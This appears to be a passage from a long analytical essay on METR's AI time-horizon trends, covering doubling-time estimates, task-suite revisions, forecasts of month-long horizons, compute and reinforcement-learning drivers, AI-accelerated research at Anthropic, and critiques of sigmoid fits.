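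That is an uncertainty of about 19% each way, much smaller than the uncertainty in any single model's horizon, where METR says the error bars have usually been a factor of two in each direction. The slope is more certain because the errors are mostly shared across models. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the line without making it steeper. Even a tenfold error of this kind would shift a forecast date by only 3.3 doubling times, or just under two years.

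Errors that depend on the length of the task are more serious, because they change the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues found such an error when they repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench time estimates were too low for the easiest tasks, so weaker models got horizons that were too short, which made later progress look faster. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several other ways of handling the human times for METR's own tasks, and none changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

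The choice of years matters more. Using only HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and models from 2023 onwards, Kwa and colleagues got 191 days, reasonably close to the full result. Using only models from 2024, they got 104 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. The two estimates for 2024 differ by nearly a factor of two. A single year has only a few leading models, so one or two of them can change the result a lot.

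Kwa and colleagues first measured only models from 2023 and 2024, and found the error bars too wide for an extrapolation. They wrote the very short SWAA tasks so that they could add GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the record back to 2019. They noticed that the trend might have sped up in 2024, but could hardly distinguish this from noise.

### How the revisions of 2026 changed the trend

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original task suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1. METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and changed 53 others, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The 95% intervals are in brackets where METR gives them.

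| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

TH1 gives 196 days here, not the original 212, because METR had added the 2025 models. The two suites agree exactly over the whole period, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if their trends shared no data. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trends use the old estimates for these models. The three models cover roughly the first half of the period, and points near either end of a line strongly influence its slope.

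The trends since 2023 differ because the early horizons fell and the later ones rose. One version of GPT-4 dropped from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and another from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It also moved the tests to different software, but found this explained only a small part of the change.

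METR describes the new trend since 2023 as 20% faster, meaning that the doubling time is about 20% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. That isn't very reassuring, because METR says the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept 155 of the original 170. A change this large from a partial replacement suggests that the doubling time depends noticeably on which tasks METR includes.

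On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the regularization of its fits, a penalty that keeps a regression's parameters from taking extreme values when there are few data. Changing the penalty changes the fitted curves, and so the horizons, even though the agents' successes and failures stay the same. The doubling times in the table and the 320-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 predate this correction.

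The horizons of new models were also becoming difficult to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the point estimates for the two models would imply a doubling time of about two months. But Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

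Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America reported that the new suite, TH2, includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The Information, a technology news site, reported that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached horizons of about one working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays both figures.

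A doubling time of 3.6 months is 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR estimated with TH1.1 for models since 2024. METR changed both the tasks and the models between the two estimates, so the difference is not evidence of a slowdown. Forecasters need horizons measured on the same task suite to compare growth rates from different years.

### Why a horizon differs from a transistor count

Unlike the transistor count of a 1971 chip, which is fixed, every point on METR's plot is a statistical estimate that any change in the tasks, the human times or the fitting method can move. METR revised the tasks more than two years after the release of the later of the two GPT-4 versions, and that model's measured horizon fell by more than half, although the model itself had not changed.

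METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, which enters only in the regression that fits the trend. The exponential trend is therefore a finding about successive models, not an automatic consequence of the logistic curve. But each point's horizontal position depends on when the company decides to release the model. If the company holds back a finished model for three months, the same horizon appears three months later on the plot.

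Human completion time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in this range were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means a straight line on METR's plot doesn't necessarily show that the underlying ability of AI systems is improving at a steady rate.

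### When would the horizon reach a month?

Kwa and colleagues used their trend to forecast when an AI agent would have a horizon of one working month, which they define as 167 hours. The same calculation is easy to repeat from a later model. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1. A month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, or 31.3 times as long. The number of doublings needed is

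log₂(10,020 / 320) = 4.97

At 196 days per doubling, that takes 974 days and gives a date in July 2028. The table repeats the calculation for the two faster rates and for both ends of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 (170 and 729 minutes).

| Horizon of Opus 4.5 | Doublings needed | 196 days per doubling | 131 days per doubling | 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 minutes | 5.88 | January 2029 | January 2028 | May 2027 |
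| 320 minutes | 4.97 | July 2028 | September 2027 | February 2027 |
| 729 minutes | 3.78 | December 2027 | April 2027 | October 2026 |

The starting point has a wide interval, but it affects the forecast date less than the choice of doubling time does. Moving from one end of the interval to the other shifts the date by 2.1 doublings, which is just over a year at the slowest rate and six months at the fastest. Using a doubling time of 89 days instead of 196 shifts the central date by almost a year and a half. All three doubling times come from the same revision and differ only in how far back the data go.

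In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that AI agents would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Eight of the nine dates in the table are before late 2028, including the central one, which uses a doubling time of 196 days, close to theirs.

The dates moved because horizons grew faster in 2025 than the long-run trend implied. On TH1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, compared with the 1.3 expected from a doubling time of 212 days. A forecast that starts from Opus 4.5, like Farmer and Lafond's random walk, treats this extra progress as permanent.

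In 2025, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had already used the faster rate, doubling every four months, to forecast a one-month horizon by the end of 2027, though its author called the exercise irresponsible. The 131-day doubling time is slightly longer than four months, but with the later starting point it gives September 2027.

The horizons reported in November 2026 offer an early check on these rates. A 40-hour working week is 7.5 times Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, or 2.9 doublings. Starting from Opus 4.5, models would reach a 40-hour horizon in August 2026 at 89 days per doubling, in December 2026 at 131 days, and in June 2027 at 196 days. If The Information's figure is right, they had reached it by November 20, well ahead of the slowest rate. The most aggressive date in the table, October 2026 for a one-month horizon, has passed without any report of such a horizon.

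Progress was also faster than Cotra had expected in January 2026. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

Going from one working week to one month takes another 2.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about seven and a half months and gives a date around the middle of 2027. If the doubling time returned to the original paper's 212 days, the date would be early 2028, still before the range that Kwa and colleagues gave. These dates combine an approximate result from TH2 with growth rates from different suites, so they could easily be off by several months.

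## What drives the AI trend: compute, training methods and AI-assisted research

Horizons lengthen because developers spend more on computing power, train models in better ways, and research new training methods, with AI now doing some of that research. The dates for a one-month horizon come from a trend line that tracks horizons over time and leaves out these inputs. A doubling time measured over past years holds only while the inputs keep growing as they did then.

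### A compute trend that failed

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, used over 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that drew researchers to deep learning. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, because the largest runs still used hardware worth only a few million dollars.

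This growth came partly from better chips, but mostly from researchers learning to run many chips in parallel and becoming willing to pay for them. Until 2014 most projects trained on one to eight graphics chips, and over the next two years the large ones used 10 to 100. Going from a handful of chips to a hundred is affordable when spending starts small, but each further tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the one before.

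In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) used the cloud prices of the time to calculate what it would cost to keep training compute on OpenAI's trend line.

| Cost of the largest training run matches | Date on the 2018 trend line |
|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme at today's scale, $450 billion | October 2024 |
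| The gross domestic product of the United States | June 2026 |

Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost of sustaining the growth in training compute would still pass US GDP in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

By 2020, training compute had already fallen below the trend line. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days that year, while a model on the trend line would have used 20,000. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.) *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimates that by 2021, a model on the line would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI's figures imply about 1,700 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, so GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as a system from two and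 a half years earlier.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, later estimated a doubling time of six months since the start of deep learning. That period includes the years OpenAI had studied, so the 3.4-month figure was probably too short even as a description of the past. AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its time and came near the end of the trend line, so it probably made the slope too steep. From May 2018 to November 2026, a 3.4-month doubling time gives a billionfold increase, while a six-month doubling time gives a 130,000-fold increase.

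Recent estimates are close to the slower rate. A 2024 analysis found that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, and Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, still uses about fourfold. Sourbut puts hardware progress at about 1.5-fold a year. Spending must therefore grow about 2.7-fold a year, or roughly 135-fold over five years, to sustain fourfold annual growth in compute.

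So far, AI companies' sales have grown fast enough to support their growing compute budgets. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But revenue can't outgrow the economy forever. Once budgets grow only as fast as the economy, Epoch AI expects compute to take substantially longer than 20 months to double.

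### From compute growth to horizon growth

How much would slower compute growth slow the growth of time horizons? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive an answer from two assumptions. The first is that the horizon h depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and an algorithmic multiplier A. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines growth in effective compute as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up compute to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows for each 1% of extra effective compute, then

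growth of h = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The second assumption is that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute of their own, and that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. With E for experimental compute,

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^b

The growth rate of A is steady only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate, so in the long run A grows λ/b times as fast as E. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the two assumptions combine into

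growth of h = γ(1 + λ/b) × g

When γ is constant, halving the exponential growth rate of compute halves the horizon's growth rate, which doubles its doubling time. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b, so the horizon's growth rate is about 0.89 times that of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months in METR's original study. The doubling time rises to 14 months if compute grows twofold a year, and to 23 months if it grows 1.5-fold.

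To forecast compute, Whitfill and colleagues used tax filings and Epoch AI's data to reconstruct OpenAI's spending from 2018 to 2025. For the years to 2030, they used the company's own projections, which The Information had reported. In these projections, compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth would stay at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards, and compared the resulting horizons with a simple extension of the old trend.

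| Milestone | Delay caused by slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week horizon at 50% success, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the remaining progress takes place after the slowdown begins. The last row shows how much depends on γ staying constant. To test whether it does, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for larger models having too little training data for their size. But the line flattened somewhat at the top,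 and they don't consider the test decisive.

METR's record can't settle the question either, because compute and horizons both grew steadily for most of it. Forecasters had the same trouble telling Wright's law from Moore's law when production grew smoothly. The years since 2023 are more informative, because horizons grew 6.9-fold a year on TH1.1 without a matching rise in the growth of training compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, the factor in the formula rises from 0.89 to about 1.4. Slower compute growth may still slow the growth of horizons in proportion, but the factor can change, and a forecast that takes the factor from 2018–2025 data starts from too slow a pace.

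The one-week horizons reported in November 2026 were well ahead of the seven-month doubling trend, so they are also evidence against the starting pace in the slowdown forecast. They don't yet test the slowdown, which is expected about two years later based on OpenAI's projections.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The usual explanation for the faster pace since 2024 is a change in training methods. Developers used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely.

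AI progress sped up at roughly the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score began growing 90% faster in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. That is too late to explain a break in April, but there are too few models to date a break to the month.

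A second analysis by Epoch AI directly compared reasoning models with others. On three of four measures, a separate line for each group fit the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that the data can't separate the effects of more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer, because developers made all these changes within a few months.

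If reinforcement learning did cause the speed-up, some of it may be temporary. Developers at first spent only a small share of their compute on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount tenfold a year while their total compute grew fourfold. At those rates, the share grows 2.5-fold a year and reaches 100% in about five years if it starts at 1%, or about two and a half years if it starts at 10%. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total compute. In early 2026 some forecasters therefore expected horizons to return to a doubling time of about seven months by 2027.

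Sourbut proposed a mechanism for this prediction. Suppose a long task consists of many subtasks, and an agent fails each one with probability P. It completes n subtasks in a row with probability (1 − P)ⁿ, which falls to one half when n is about 0.69/P. Halving P therefore doubles the horizon. Sourbut guessed that P falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of relevant training data, much as costs do under Wright's law. Horizons would then grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of the data.

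Reinforcement learning supplies such data, because a model can practise programming or mathematics for as long as someone pays for the compute. Sourbut estimated that this practice was growing perhaps tenfold a year and thought its growth could slow to fourfold as early as 2026. Under the proportional rule, that slowdown would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to 6 months. Growth of 1.5-fold a year, the pace of hardware alone, would lengthen it to about 20 months.

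The Information's figure for the doubling time was still 3.6 months in November 2026, with no sign of the slowdown. A doubling time fitted over several years can hide a slowdown in the last few months, and the slowdown was predicted to appear by 2027. It is also possible that gains from reinforcement learning did begin to shrink but AI-assisted research made up the difference.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

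Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI had sped up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they studied the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

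The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the rate of improvement is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't account for the choice of method. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the last figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

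An index also has no natural unit, so stretching the upper part of its scale would make recent progress look faster. Similarly, time horizons can grow at a different rate from the underlying ability. A doubling in the pace of progress on this index therefore doesn't imply that the doubling time of horizons has halved.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its opening notice that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted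 evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full access would not have removed the uncertainty.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public risk report in August said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

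Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by the old rate of progress, could explain the results from public models alone. Adding unreleased internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An acceleration inside a company may therefore take months to appear in METR's horizon plot, which uses release dates.

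### How much faster researchers must work

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity.

First, researchers improve algorithms, but capabilities also depend on training compute, which grows no faster than before. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, the central estimate of Whitfill and colleagues. In natural logarithms, these rates are 1.39 and 1.25, which add up to 2.64. To double that total while compute stays at 1.39, algorithms must improve at a rate of 3.89, about three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

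Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and only labour increases, labour must grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times the labour. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates that labour must increase roughly tenfold, meaning each researcher does ten days of work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and wait for one another.

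Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which agrees surprisingly well. But self-reports have misled researchers before. In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by about 4% for new recruits. METR thinks the real savings could be much larger, because the trial missed many of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

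Code output suggests a larger effect at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming a line of code is worth as much as before, Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Colleagues at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.

It is also uncertain how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fivefold speedup would be enough, and interprets the AI Futures model as requiring an eightfold one. Anthropic had suggested that doubling progress would take about ten times the uplift it was then observing, or roughly fortyfold. If Anthropic's figure is right, AI probably caused much less of the measured acceleration than METR thinks.

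### When each doubling takes less time

If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, growth can become superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Time horizons might grow superexponentially even without this feedback. METR staff member Thomas Kwa sees a good argument that an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite horizon, because no task that people can do would be too long for it. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially.

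A simple model shows how much depends on the size of the effect. Let the next doubling take T months, and let every later one take d times as long as the one before it. The time needed for n doublings is

T(1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

When d is 1, growth is exponential and n doublings take nT in total. When d is below 1, the total time never exceeds T/(1 − d), however many doublings occur. With T at four months and d at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months. The table compares this case with the two alternatives.

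| Time for each doubling | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last (d = 0.9) | 16 months | 26 months | 35 months |
| Constant (d = 1) | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 10% longer than the last (d = 1.1) | 24 months | 64 months | 19 years |

The AI Futures model, a forecast by the non-profit AI Futures Project, has a parameter of this kind but applies it to effective compute instead of time. The parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. The model's outputs include the arrival date of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR warns that changing this parameter alone can move that date from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating the parameter.

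The model's developers came to share this concern. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They developed two other ways to set this milestone, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the second method, they subtract one from the speed-up factor, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend that trend. This avoids having to interpret very long horizons, but it is still a doubling-time extrapolation, and the speed-up is hard to measure.

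Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's later assessment of Anthropic implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's whole human research staff, moved to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Overall, they judge that such a system will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

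Filtering the runs this way is reasonable if METR's estimate is right, but the forecast then depends on one uncertain measurement and on the least expected part of the model. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later. A true speed-up of 1.3-fold, which METR considers possible, would presumably move them later still.

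### Diminishing returns and scarce compute

Research that speeds up now may not keep accelerating. AI research may face diminishing returns like those in the chip industry, which needed ever more researchers to maintain the same pace of improvement. In that case, a one-time increase in research productivity would speed up progress only temporarily.

Whitfill and colleagues' formula can be used to estimate the effect of a jump in research labour, in a version where labour L and experimental compute both improve algorithms. They cite an estimate that labour has a weight of 0.67 at OpenAI. Multiplying this by λ/b, which is 0.95, gives 0.64, so each 1% of extra labour eventually improves algorithms by about 0.64%. If labour jumps tenfold and then returns to its old growth rate, algorithms end up 10^0.64, or about 4.3 times, as efficient as they would have been. That gain equals about 14 months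 of ordinary algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, after which progress returns to its old rate.

With a fixed amount of compute, growth can keep accelerating only if effective labour rises fast enough, as algorithms improve, to outweigh the growing difficulty of improving them further. Under the same estimates, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must raise effective labour by a factor of at least 2^(1/0.64), or almost three. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency would let the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers, but each would also have to become about 1.5 times as productive. Whether better models achieve this is the main open question in the argument for runaway growth. The exponents behind the threshold are rough estimates for one company.

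*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the Anthropic findings strengthen the first stage most, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour.

A shortage of compute could stop the process at the second stage. Some economists hold that extra labour achieves little unless compute grows with it. Davidson replies that a roughly twofold speed-up without faster compute growth rules out the strong version of this view. A bottleneck could still begin later, when researchers have far more ideas than they can test. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, which no amount of labour can replace. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year,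 but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

Sourbut also expects data to be a constraint. AI can easily practise programming and mathematics, but medical research and work with physical objects require real-world data, and skills from one field may transfer poorly to another. Automated research could therefore lengthen time horizons much faster on software tasks, which make up most of METR's task suites, than on other kinds of work.

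The feedback also affects the forecast of a compute slowdown, whose main version leaves out labour and so rules out runaway growth from software alone. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff, growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But if AI raised effective labour tenfold every year, horizons would grow slightly faster than before under the same formula, even with compute growth cut from fourfold to twofold a year. Davidson is unsure whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation, but expects automation to make progress two to three times faster even without continued acceleration.

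## Whether the data can show a coming slowdown or speed-up

Slower compute growth would lengthen the doubling time of horizons, and automated research would shorten it. Several forecasters have tried to spot either change early from the horizons alone. They used results from the same few dozen models, but their conclusions range from a plateau within months to growth that keeps accelerating.

### How little the early part of an S-curve reveals

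Suppose the longest horizon is one minute in year 0 and at first doubles every six months. The table shows two logistic curves that start this way, one leveling off at 40 hours and the other at 4,000 hours.

| Year | Ceiling of 40 hours | Ceiling of 4,000 hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 |
| 2 | 15.9 minutes | 16.0 minutes | 1.01 |
| 4 | 231 minutes | 256 minutes | 1.1 |
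| 6 | 25 hours | 67 hours | 2.7 |
| 8 | 39 hours | 858 hours | 22 |

In year 4 the curves are 11% apart, while METR's error bars for a single model have usually extended a factor of two in each direction. By then the lower curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, but its doubling time has risen only from 6 months to 6.6. Nobody could tell from the measurements which curve the trend was following, and four years later the horizons differ 22-fold.

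METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to its trend. It has seen no evidence that growth is slowing, and when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small differences in them "yield wildly different asymptotes". This instability is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

### A turning point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best-fitting curve had its turning point on June 6, 2025, eight months before publication. At the turning point, a logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling, and the number of minutes it gains each month stops growing and starts to shrink.

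*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR horizons from around that date of 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted ceiling must therefore have been roughly 200 minutes.

This result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured the misfit. They minimized the squared error in minutes, whereas METR minimizes it in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve predicts 10.8 minutes for GPT-4 instead of the measured 5.4, and 110 minutes for GPT-5 instead of the measured 137. The squared error for GPT-5 is then 25 times as large as that for GPT-4 in minutes, but only a tenth as large in logarithms.

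Fitting in minutes therefore gives almost no weight to the models before 2024. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and the June 2025 turning point, passing through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, would give GPT-4 a horizon of about 11 seconds. That is nearly 30 times too short, but it adds only a five-minute error to the fit. Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits these data better, because METR's measurement errors are proportional to the horizon. An error of a factor of two either way puts GPT-5's horizon anywhere from 69 to 274 minutes, so a curve that passes within a few minutes of the latest points is partly fitting noise.

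Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error. The last column shows the square root of that error. In three of the curves, base ability and reasoning ability grow separately.

| Curve | What the fit optimized | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Error in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | Likelihood of successes and failures | 204 | 14 minutes |
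| METR's exponential | Error in logarithms | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | Likelihood of successes and failures | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | Likelihood of successes and failures | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve that was fitted to minimize that error. The model in the last row, which combines two exponentials, can reproduce METR's single exponential almost exactly by shrinking its reasoning term to nearly zero, so it should do no worse when fitted to minimize the same error. Its error is more than eight times as large because it was fitted to optimize a different quantity.

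Ge and colleagues also scored each curve on the same 15 points they had used to fit it. Extra parameters nearly always help in such a comparison, and the sigmoid has three while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the comparison unfair.

Their complaint about METR's evidence is sounder. METR reported an R² of 0.98 for its exponential, meaning that a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. But growth can slow a lot before R² falls much. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 40-hour curve's yearly values from year 0 to year 6 has an R² of 0.993, even though by year 6 the curve has passed 60% of its ceiling and is growing at little more than a third of its initial rate.

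### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. In their account, language models first improved because developers scaled up data and model size, until the cost became prohibitive. Training for reasoning then kept the growth going. They write the horizon of a model released on date d as

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When b and r are both sigmoids, the fitted turning points are November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. The second date was still in the future, so it came from the rising part of a curve, for which only a handful of reasoning models existed.

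They support the model with a theorem about products of sigmoids. It concerns k technologies that improve at the same speed and have evenly spaced turning points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α ≥ 2

Here x is time and σ is the standard sigmoid, e^x/(1 + e^x). Each factor grows like e^x well before its turning point and is close to 1 well after it. Before time 0, all k factors are growing, so f grows like e^(kx). After j turning points, only k − j factors are still growing, so f grows roughly like e^((k−j)x). After the last turning point, f stays between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1.

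To prove this, Ge and colleagues bound the two groups of factors separately. The factors past their turning points fall short of 1 by amounts that shrink geometrically, so their product can't drop below 1/4. The others are close to exponentials, whose exponents add up to a multiple of 1 + 2 + … + (k − j). Between the first and last turning points, f therefore follows

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

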